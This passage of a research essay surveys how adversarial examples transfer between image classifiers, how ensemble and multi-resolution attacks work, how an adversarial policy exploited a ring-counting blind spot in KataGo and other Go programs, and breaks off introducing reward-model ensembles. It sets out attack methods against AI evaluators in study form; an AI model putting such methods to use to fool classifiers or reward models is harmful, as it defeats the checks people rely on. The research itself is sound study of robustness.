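*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a blog post about the method, reports that different architectures had an average similarity score of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The score was much lower on inverted images, so much of the apparent agreement between ordinary networks came from features that occur together in photographs. But Jones and colleagues found that architectures became more similar as the networks became more robust. A robust network's features also overlapped with those of many ordinary networks, more than the other way round, as one would expect if ordinary networks use robust features along with others of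 their own.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar pattern using a different measure, which is whether one network also ignores the changes that another ignores. On CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNets were already similar to each other, and adversarial training also made ResNets and VGG networks more similar to each other.

Later evidence contradicts the strong version of the claim, that all robust networks for a task are practically the same. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three data sets. Similarity rose with robustness on all three data sets when inverted images were used, but with ordinary images it rose consistently only on the full ImageNet.

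Klabunde and colleagues also found that robust networks' predictions on ordinary pictures agreed with each other less often than standard networks' predictions did. Robust networks make more mistakes, which leaves more room to disagree, but differences in accuracy couldn't explain the whole gap. They then kept the hidden layers of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained new final layers on top. The new versions agreed more often than the original robust networks, and more often than standard ones, except for pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet18.

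So the robust networks had learned similar features but turned them into labels differently. Targeted transfer can fail even when models share robust features, just as Waseda and colleagues' results suggest it can fail when they share non-robust ones.

### Newer tests with robust surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer between a larger set of robust networks. They trained 36 architectures to resist changes of 2/255, then chose four small surrogates and eight large held-out networks, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack averages gradients over darker copies of the picture and can change the picture by up to 16/255. The last two columns show the held-out networks' accuracy under attack. The clean accuracies are averages of the paper's per-network figures.

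| Held-out networks | Clean pictures | Attack from ordinary surrogates | Attack from robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues emphasize the 13.2% and conclude that robust networks are especially good at attacking one another, but some of the difference already exists on clean images. Attacks made with robust surrogates lower accuracy by about 51 percentage points in both groups of held-out networks, although this is a larger share of the robust networks' accuracy. The contrast is clearest in the bottom row, where attacks made with ordinary surrogates lower accuracy only slightly and those made with robust surrogates lower it a great deal.

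The results for individual pairs show more about which features are shared. An ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. Ordinary surrogates also produced stronger attacks between the ordinary versions of the two EfficientNets (14.4% accuracy against 22.9%) and the two vision transformers (33.9% against 39.5%). Across families, robust surrogates usually produced the stronger attacks. Related networks seem to share many non-robust features, which an ordinary surrogate can exploit, but networks of different designs have more in common in their robust features.

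All of these attacks were untargeted and had a large budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that such a test can count general damage to the picture as transfer. Their main test used a budget of 4/255 and only pictures that every network classified correctly before the attack. They compared four ordinary and four robust classifiers, with two convolutional networks and two transformers in each group.

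They also mapped which pixels each network is sensitive to. For every pixel value, they took the gradient of the loss on the clean picture and recorded +1 or −1 for its sign, or 0 if it was very small. They computed the cosine similarity between the maps of pairs of networks. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary networks, and between an ordinary and a robust one, but consistently positive between robust networks.

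A near-zero similarity doesn't rule out transfer. If two linear models have gradients at an angle θ, an attack along the first model's gradient changes the second model's score by cos θ times as much as an equally long attack along the second model's own gradient. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore enough for transfer if a held-out model would change its answer after a fiftieth of the budget along its own gradient. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.02 would still mean that the networks had something in common. The maps also describe only the starting point, and a multi-step attack moves away from it.

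At the smaller budget, though, transfer between classifiers was rare.

| Surrogate and held-out networks | Average transfer, 4/255 | Average transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Four robust networks to one another | 5.8% | 37.2% |

The 5.8% transfer rate understates how much the robust networks' weaknesses overlap, because these networks are hard to fool. Direct attacks on them succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Dividing the transfer rate by the rate for direct attacks on the same network gives about 18% on average, compared with roughly 3% for the ordinary networks if direct attacks nearly always fool them. The robust networks share more of their weaknesses than the ordinary ones do, but 5.8% is much lower than the paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, suggests.

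Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a much higher rate, 80.4%, for purifiers, which clean up an image before classification. But every purifier passed its output to the same ResNet-50, so the result is weak evidence about features that separate networks learn. They also found substantial transfer between robust image encoders that feed a language model. An attack on one encoder, FARE, caused errors 11.6% of the time with another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack on SimCLIP. But both encoders are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP and were used with the same language model, so they are far from independent.

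### Perturbations that influence people

By definition, people still see the original picture in an adversarial example, but robust networks give some reason to think that the perturbation can mean something to them. Klabunde and colleagues show inverted images of a fish. Those from robust networks contain recognizable fins and scales, while those from ordinary networks look almost exactly like the seed picture. Awad and colleagues found that a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. These are only examples, but they suggest that robust networks use features closer to those that people use.

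In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled several networks at once and showed the resulting pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The participants had to choose quickly between two labels, and the perturbations shifted their choices towards the attacker's label, even when the picture showed neither option. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and general texture the same. This had much less effect, so the shift wasn't just due to the pictures being harder to see.

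Such brief viewing might leave people with only a crude first impression. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither contained one. People chose the version that the attack pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value changed by more than 2/255.

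The perturbations affected people far less than they affected networks. Participants who had to choose between two labels, or between two versions of a photograph, showed a slight bias towards the target label, but none mistook a vase for a cat. Even a slight bias in that direction is hard to explain unless the perturbation contains something that human vision also associates with cats. Type B features would explain it well. Type C features could explain it only if people had learned the same regularities from the world, and then those regularities would not be artefacts of a data set.

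A feature isn't a safe target just because people respond to it, either. The altered image of the vase looks very slightly more like a cat to both the networks and the participants, but it still shows a vase.

### What follows from transfer

Whether a feature is shared and whether it is robust are separate questions. Ordinary networks of the same family share non-robust features, while robust networks of different families share features that resist at least small perturbations. Nakkiran's bugs are fragile and hardly shared. A transferred perturbation can use both robust and non-robust features. Suppose a held-out network's score for "dog" minus its score for "ostrich" is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part.

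| Perturbation | Robust part | Non-robust part | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Made on an ordinary surrogate | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Made on a slightly robust surrogate | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Only the last perturbation fools the network. It reverses the non-robust part and weakens the robust part without reversing it. Neither change would have been enough alone, so it would be misleading to say that the example transferred because of non-robust features.

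Transfer does support a weaker conclusion about robustness. In the two-label setting, let a network's score be a sum of features f_i with positive weights w_i. The attacker has to use one perturbation against all the features together, so

$$\inf_{\delta}\; y\sum_i w_i f_i(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\,\inf_{\delta}\; y f_i(x+\delta)$$

If every feature is robustly useful, the right-hand side is positive on average, so the score is robustly useful too. So if an attack makes the score's average agreement with the label negative, at least one feature must be non-robust at that budget. The argument requires the attack to succeed on most of the data. If only a fifth of the examples transfer, the average may well stay positive.

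The perturbation budget also limits the conclusions one can draw. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24, more than 240 times the budget of 0.1 used to train the slightly robust surrogates in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. A feature can be robust to changes of 0.1 but not to changes of 24. To show that networks share features that even small changes can disrupt, researchers need transfer at small budgets or evidence like the fixed relabelling experiment.

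Shared robust features are better candidates for natural abstractions than shared non-robust ones, since they hold up under some optimization. But the networks also share the limits of these features. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues increased the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255, average transfer between their robust classifiers rose more than sixfold. Some of that increase comes from general damage to the pictures. The rest comes from perturbations that are too large for the networks' robust features to withstand and that cause several networks to fail together.

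## Optimizing one input against several models

A perturbation optimized against one surrogate model may fool only that model. An ensemble attack optimizes a single perturbation against several surrogates at once, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one of them. If a held-out model also assigns the attacker's label, the attack has probably found something that many networks respond to. Transfer alone doesn't establish whether the image now shows what the label names.

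### The ensemble objective

Suppose the attacker has K surrogates, with weights w₁ to w_K that sum to 1, and wants the label t. The usual objective is a weighted sum of the losses for that label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, L(\theta_i,\, x+\delta,\, t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The gradient of this sum is the weighted average of the surrogates' gradients. To see what the averaging does, suppose that all gradients have the same length and that any two models, including the held-out one, have gradients with cosine similarity c. With equal weights, the cosine similarity between the average gradient and the held-out model's gradient is

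$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,c}}$$

For K = 1 this is c, and as K grows it approaches √c. If c is 0.02, the similarity rises to 0.039 with four surrogates and 0.106 with 64, and its limit is 0.141. It rises because the parts of the gradients common to all the models add up, while the parts specific to each model point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A direction that only one of 64 surrogates responds to keeps 1/64 of its strength in the average.

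Attacks can also combine the models by averaging their outputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, averaged the surrogates' probabilities for the target label and took the logarithm of the result. Many later attacks average the raw scores. The choice changes how much one unfooled surrogate affects the total loss. Suppose three surrogates give the target label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.001. The average probability is 0.74, for a loss of only 0.30, which can't fall much further. The average of the four separate losses is 1.73, nearly all of it from the fourth model. In the 2016 experiments, the surrogates gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the pictures optimized against them.

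### From one surrogate to four

Those experiments were the first large test of targeted transfer on ImageNet. Yanpei Liu and colleagues used five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They then held out each network in turn and attacked the other four together.

| Held-out network | Target label, best single surrogate | Target label, four surrogates |
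|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

Random noise never produced the target label in any of the networks.

The ensemble attack also changed the images more, with a root mean square change of about 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with about 23 for single surrogates. Both are large, since a budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. But the extra distortion doesn't fully explain why the ensemble attack worked better. Yanpei Liu and colleagues report that larger changes didn't help the single-surrogate attacks. In their untargeted tests, the ensemble attack made smaller changes than the single-surrogate attacks (about 17 against 23) and still left the held-out networks with at most 6% accuracy, compared with 5% to 39% for single surrogates.

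Some of that help came from surrogates in the same architecture family as the held-out model. The surrogates for each held-out ResNet included two other ResNets, and the ResNets have the three highest rates in the table. GoogLeNet, which had no surrogate from its own family, has the lowest.

The commercial image classifier Clarifai.com was a more independent test, because the researchers knew neither its design nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They sent it targeted pictures made on VGG-16 alone and on an ensemble of four networks. By their own subjective count, it gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the VGG-16 pictures and 76% of the ensemble pictures, and labels close to the target to 2% and 18%. It labeled one picture of a viaduct, whose target was "window screen", as "window" and "wall". So at least some of what the four networks shared extended to a model that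 other people had built for different labels, though the target label usually did not carry over.

They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost orthogonal. When c is that small, by the formula above, combining K surrogates multiplies the similarity to a held-out model's gradient by nearly √K while K is small.

### Why more surrogates help

The gradient changes as the picture moves, so the averaging argument covers only the first step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, look instead at where an attack ends up. Let p_i be the nearest point at which model i's loss is lowest, and let H_i be the matrix of second derivatives there, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around it. The expected loss on a model drawn at random is then approximately

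$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta_i,\,p_i,\,t)+\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\right]$$

The first term is probably small everywhere, so transfer depends on the second term, which is small if the loss is flat around each model's optimum and the models' optima are close together.

A simple case shows how much the number of surrogates can do by itself. Let every model's loss have the same curvature h in each of d dimensions, and let the optima scatter independently around a common centre with variance σ² per dimension. The best point for K surrogates is the mean of their optima. Its expected excess loss on a held-out model is

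$$\frac{h\,d\,\sigma^2}{2}\left(1+\frac1K\right)$$

Going from one surrogate to infinitely many only halves this loss. To reduce it further, the attacker has to find a region where the models are less sensitive (smaller h) or agree more closely (smaller σ²).

Chen and colleagues built an attack to look for such regions. It first steps to a nearby image that is less effective as an attack and computes the next move from there, which favours flat regions. It also takes small steps against each surrogate in turn and then moves in the direction of the sum of those steps, which favours points where the surrogates' gradients agree. They ran untargeted attacks on six surrogates (four ordinary ResNets and two robust networks) with a budget of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on 31 other models and defences. When combined with an existing method that alters the image's frequencies, the attack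 fooled most of the ordinary networks more than 99% of the time.

Against a vision transformer, the version that steps through the surrogates in turn did nearly 30 percentage points better than a standard attack that averages their scores. Chen and colleagues explain that one surrogate resembled the transformer, and that simple averaging let the others outweigh it. If so, the attack succeeded through something those two models shared, which the other five surrogates may not have had. This weakens any inference from rising transfer to universal features, because adding surrogates also raises the chance that one of them closely resembles the held-out model.

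*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives a related trade-off in theory. The paper splits the error of an ensemble attack, meaning how far it falls short of the most transferable perturbation, into vulnerability and diversity, and shows that an attacker can't improve both without limit.

### Sixty-four surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use only a handful of models. Another group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number from 1 to 64. The surrogates ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, and the seven held-out networks included Swin transformers and ConvNeXts, which were not among the surrogate designs. The researchers perturbed 100 photographs towards five labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird) with a budget of 8/255, using Chen and colleagues' attack combined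 with the frequency method. The targeted success rate fitted

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log K + C$$

Every doubling of the number of surrogates therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α depended on the held-out model's architecture, and C depended on the target and other settings. With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which ones the researchers picked. In a comparison of attack methods under the same settings, this method reached 58% to 79% on three held-out networks with "car" or "ship" as the target.

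The logarithmic fit covers 1 to 64 surrogates and can't hold indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%. It also doesn't follow from the theory in the same paper. If the surrogates are independent draws from the population of models the attacker wants to fool, the excess loss eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so each doubling of K should halve the remaining excess loss. Chuan Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent draws, because the surrogates and held-out networks were all trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a reason to expect convergence and the logarithm as an empirical finding. Because the models share training data, regularities of ImageNet could again explain some of the transfer.

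The optimizer also mattered. With a standard momentum attack, the average gradient shrank towards zero as surrogates were added, because their gradients conflicted. Success still improved with more surrogates, but the clear logarithmic trend appeared only with methods that reduce these conflicts. This may explain why the basic targeted ensemble attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark almost never produced the chosen label, despite twice the budget. In the same benchmark, a single surrogate did far better when the attack also transformed the image, so extra surrogates aren't necessary, and adding them isn't enough if the optimizer is poor.

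Chuan Liu and colleagues conjecture that the gradients conflict because those of ordinary networks mostly lack meaning and point in random directions. On that view, each surrogate's own gradient is mainly noise, and what 64 surrogates have in common is a small remainder. The remainder seems to include some robust features. When the ensemble of ordinary networks grew, its success against two adversarially trained networks rose by more than 20%, and against a purifier that uses a diffusion model by more than 30%. Single ordinary surrogates had done very little against robust networks in the earlier experiments. (The two adversarially trained networks had learned from one-step attacks, however, which give weaker protection than the methods that came later.)

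### Agreement without a changed label

These success rates do not measure whether the pictures acquired the property that the target label names. In the toy task, where each model averages 10,000 of 20,000 weak coordinates, the label y is fixed in advance, so it is possible to distinguish changing the models' outputs from changing the property itself.

Let every model use a random half of the coordinates. The attacker now knows k surrogates and shifts every coordinate that at least one of them uses by 0.06 against the label. A coordinate escapes all k surrogates with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the attack covers a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the held-out model's inputs. Putting this fraction into the formula for one surrogate gives the held-out model an accuracy of

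$$\Phi\left(3\,(2^{1-k}-1)\right)$$

In the last column of the table, the total length of the perturbation is instead limited to 6, the length of the one-surrogate attack, and the attacker follows the average gradient. Two random halves overlap by half, so c is 0.5 in the formula for the cosine similarity. The held-out model's accuracy is Φ(3 − 6 × similarity).

| Surrogates | Share of inputs covered | Accuracy, limit per coordinate | Accuracy, limit on total length |
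|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.7% | 32% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Very many | 100% | 0.13% | 11% |

Optimizing an input against three surrogates is enough to fool a model the attacker has never seen almost every time. With very many surrogates, a committee of any size would agree almost unanimously on the wrong label, even though y is unchanged in every row. The models agree because they use the same coordinates, which the attacker has set, so their agreement carries no more information about y than those coordinates do.

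The table also shows how transfer can grow even when no single feature is common to all the models. Each new surrogate adds some coordinates that the others don't use, and the held-out model uses half of them. A rising curve is therefore equally compatible with features shared by all the models and with different features shared by different subsets of them.

The last two columns show that the gain from extra surrogates depends on how the perturbation is limited. Under a limit per coordinate, extra surrogates let the attacker change more coordinates, so the total length grows from 6 to 7.3 and then 7.9. With the length held fixed, the gain from a second and third surrogate is much smaller. The effect on length is less extreme for photographs, because an ordinary network has some gradient at nearly every pixel. A sign-based attack on one surrogate therefore already changes most pixels by the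 full amount allowed, and further surrogates mainly affect whether each pixel is increased or decreased.

### Recognizable patterns in averaged perturbations

The toy model assumes the attacker can move the coordinates without changing anything a person would notice. Some experiments suggest this gets harder as the number of models grows. Chuan Liu and colleagues report that, with the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255, their perturbations looked more like the target object as the ensemble grew from 1 to 64 networks. They judged this by eye from a few examples.

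Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people could identify features in adversarial perturbations. They used 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they computed untargeted perturbations on 270 networks separately, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged all 2,700 perturbations. Averaging keeps what the perturbations have in common, as an ensemble attack does, but no perturbation was optimized against several networks jointly.

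A single network's perturbation looked like noise, but the average across the 270 networks looked like the object in the photograph with light and dark reversed. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast enlarged, picked the photograph's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time (chance was 5%). VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, had an accuracy of 56.0% on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% on those from a single ResNet-50. Without the added noise, the shapes were fainter but still visible.

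The averaged perturbations also lowered accuracy much more. Menn and colleagues kept only the signs of each perturbation and set the size of every change to 0.02, about 5/255. The averaged perturbations then reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. The single-network perturbations reduced it only to 63.3%, even though one of the four networks was the ResNet-50 used to produce them.

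Averaging can bring out something that is only a tiny part of each perturbation. If a fraction c of the squared length of every perturbation is common to all networks and the rest is independent, the common fraction in the average of K perturbations is

$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/K}$$

For c = 0.02 and K = 270, this is 85%. So the result shows that ordinary perturbations contain a recognizable shared part. It gives little information about how large that part is in any one perturbation, or how much it contributes to fooling models when an attacker uses only one surrogate.

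Menn and colleagues cut the averaged perturbations along the outline of the object to test whether the recognizable part fools the networks. The part inside the outline lowered accuracy to 32–37%, depending on the attack, while the part outside lowered it to 61–69%, even though the inside part covered slightly less area. This shows that the networks are most sensitive where the object is, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the recognizable shapes, because the inside part also includes any unrecognizable patterns there that the networks share.

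People recognized the *original* class in the perturbations. The perturbation for a tree frog is a negative of the frog, so adding it lowers the contrast of the features that make the frog recognizable. Menn and colleagues call this masking. In their leading example, a DenseNet-121 classified the original photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% confidence and the changed one as an African chameleon with 81.0% confidence. The attack weakened a pattern that the networks shared for "frog", but it did not add a chameleon to the picture. At normal contrast, people still see a frog in the changed photograph.

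Targeted attacks bear more directly on what happens when someone raises a feature, but the evidence from them is thinner. Menn and colleagues show a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger", with more orange fur, stronger stripes and eyes that turn from blue to orange, and a hen pushed towards "cock", with a larger, redder crest. These are real properties of tigers and cocks, and a person would say the changes go in the right direction. But the researchers deliberately chose pairs of similar animals. For distant pairs, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to get from one to the other, and different networks' perturbations follow different ones, so they tend to cancel out when averaged. Networks seem to agree more on how to add a property when there is less to add.

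### What several resolutions contribute

An ensemble of ordinary classifiers can only filter out patterns that the classifiers don't share. If all of them respond to some fine texture, using 64 of them filters it out no better than using one. Shrinking the picture, by contrast, weakens fine patterns whether or not the classifiers share them. Shrinking by a factor of r averages each block of r × r pixels into one, which reduces random changes of size ε to about ε/r but leaves a change that is uniform over the block at ε. At r = 8, the random changes lose about seven eighths of their size. A classifier that has to give the same answer at every resolution should therefore be hard to fool with fine patterns, including those that every ordinary network responds to.

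Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built such a classifier in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). It receives copies of one picture at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several of its layers, so the "ensemble" is inside a single network. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on why different minds form similar concepts, describes attacks on it. One attack turns a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark contour and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turns an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. People can see what each change is for, which is rarely true of attacks on ordinary classifiers.

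A re-evaluation found that the classifier is not robust, so the result is weaker evidence that optimizing against a better-built classifier has to create some of the property itself. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr trace the apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples they would lead to. The classifier's random noise and its way of combining predictions both had this effect. Using attacks adapted to the defence and a budget of 8/255, they reduced its accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

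A change of 8/255 per pixel value is too small to turn an elephant green. Both recognizable edits and small deceptive changes to the same picture could therefore change the classifier's output, and the first attacks found only the recognizable edits because the gradients didn't lead to the deceptive changes. The pictures one search produces are weak evidence about what a stronger search would find.

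In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Jonathan Whitaker used several resolutions in the optimization of the image instead of in the classifier. They write a picture as a sum of layers, from a single colour for the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjust all the layers together until CLIP's response matches a description. This produces recognizable pictures of the thing described without training an image generator, whereas adjusting the pixels directly produces adversarial patterns. This is probably because each value in a coarse layer affects a whole block of pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients over that block. Fine patterns mostly cancel in that sum, but large shapes don't.

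CLIP and its score for the description are the same in both cases, so whether a high-scoring picture has the property depends here on how the search represents the picture. A designer can restrict the search in this way for photographs because real objects are known to have large-scale structure. The restriction comes from that knowledge about pictures, not from agreement among classifiers.

### What larger budgets contribute

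The most convincing target objects appear when the budget is large. Chuan Liu and colleagues used all 64 classifiers at a budget of 64/255 to make pictures that show cats' fur, vehicles' tyres, cargo on ships, deer's antlers and birds' feathers. They remark that the attack at this point becomes a way of generating images. But these pictures differ from the earlier ones in budget and, for most comparisons, also in the number of surrogates, so we can't tell from them which change made the objects recognizable.

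The three ingredients do different things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| Ingredient | What it does to the perturbation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More models | Filters out patterns that few of them share | Transfer rises at a fixed budget; people recognize averaged perturbations once enlarged |
| Several resolutions | Filters out fine patterns, shared or not | Recognizable edits and pictures, but small changes still fooled the classifier built this way |
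| Larger budget | Makes room to draw parts of the target | Fur, tyres and antlers at 64/255 |

If the attack draws a complete deer, the label "deer" is correct, because the optimization has produced a deer as well as a high score for one. But the list from the 64 classifiers consists of parts, drawn over the textures of the original photograph. Antlers are excellent evidence of a deer in ordinary photographs, and many networks have learned to use them, so a picture with antlers on something that isn't a deer can get a high "deer" score from all those networks at once.

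## Stronger optimization against shared evaluators: Go programs and reward models

Image attacks usually make only small changes to a photograph. A search has much more freedom in Go and in language model training. The score it optimizes against also represents something people care about, such as whether a group of stones is safe or whether an answer is good. In both settings, separately trained models have made some of the same mistakes.

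### A blind spot in Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group that the opponent can't capture is alive, and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search per move is measured in visits.

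Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It started from random weights and played first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones with more search. It used KataGo's network to predict the replies when planning its moves.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After a hand-written rule blocked this, a new adversary found a deeper weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

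This adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat it, so it doesn't win by being good at Go.

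Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. A player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win almost no games against such opponents, so these rates suggest some transfer, though they would be poor for an image attack. They also understate how much the programs have in common, because the adversary needs its opponent to play the moves that form a ring, and it was choosing its own moves as if it were playing KataGo.

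Two other tests avoid this problem. David Wu, KataGo's developer, set up test positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, he reported that all three programs badly misjudged the rings. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

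### A cheaper way to count liberties

Wu thinks the error comes from how the network counts liberties. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. An easy way to count is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count it receives from one side and pass the total on to the other. If ℓ_i is the number of liberties touching stone i, the message it sends to the right is

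$$m_i = \ell_i + m_{i-1}$$

and a similar message travels left. A stone gets the group's total by adding its own liberties to the two messages that arrive.

Suppose a group has 20 stones and six liberties, each touching only one stone. If the stones form a line, the messages stop at the ends and every stone's total is six. If they form a closed ring, the messages keep circulating. After 20 steps, each direction has delivered a count of six, so every stone's total is at least 12. After 40 steps it is at least 24, so a ring that is close to capture looks safe.

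To count correctly, the network has to keep track of which points it has already included, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network gains little in training from learning the better method. In many positions, breaking the ring was enough to correct KataGo's judgement, even when the group inside remained surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was right in outline, though not necessarily in detail.

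Readers of the essay disagreed about what this means for the natural abstraction hypothesis. One saw it as evidence against the hypothesis, because liberties are a very clear concept in a game with simple rules, yet KataGo had learned something that matched the concept almost everywhere in normal play and failed under attack. Another thought KataGo had found a flawed approximation to the natural concept of a living group. Wu replied that there are two simple abstractions, and that counting the distinct empty points around a group is mathematically more elegant, but the running total is easier to compute.

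If Wu is right, Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are approximately discrete may survive, since the two counts are different procedures rather than points on a continuum. His argument that a rough pointer is enough to pick out one abstraction is weaker, because ordinary games barely distinguish the two counts and a pointer made from them could pick out either. Convergence among several programs did not resolve this ambiguity, because they seem to have converged on the count that is easier to compute.

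### What the Go programs have in common

The programs attacked in 2022 probably all used convolutional networks and learned mainly by self-play, so either could explain the error they shared. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant points in a single layer. They trained it only by self-play and estimated that, with enough search, it reached the level of top human players. They also tested two kinds of adversarial training. New adversaries beat the transformer and both adversarially trained systems with variants of the ring strategy.

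| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training that includes ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer, no adversarial training | 78% | 65,536 |

The transformer result is better evidence of a shared error than most results on images, because the transformer had a different architecture from KataGo and was trained on different games. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The result is also evidence against the narrow version of Wu's theory, in which the network miscounts because it can only pass messages between neighbours. Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. His broader explanation, that the correct method is harder to learn and helps little on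 the training data, could still be true.

Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause of the vulnerability. Training only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They also mention a network that combines convolution with a transformer and learned from existing games instead of self-play. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. This result doesn't rule out self-play as a cause, because some of those games came from convolutional Go programs.

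Rarity in the training data can't be the whole explanation either. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the retraining games were against the latest adversary. The final program beat the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The new adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the retraining did help. Each adversary makes a different kind of ring, varying in size or in the group inside. People find these differences minor, but the retrained programs generalized poorly from one kind to the next. They may have learned to recognize particular rings without replacing the faulty count.

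Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A search for the worst cases often reaches positions that are very rare in ordinary play, so an evaluator that is right in 99.9% of ordinary games may be wrong in most of the games the search produces.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models to produce answers that people prefer. Since people can't rate every answer, a reward model learns to predict their preferences from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Under the usual assumption, the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to y₁ for prompt x is

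$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

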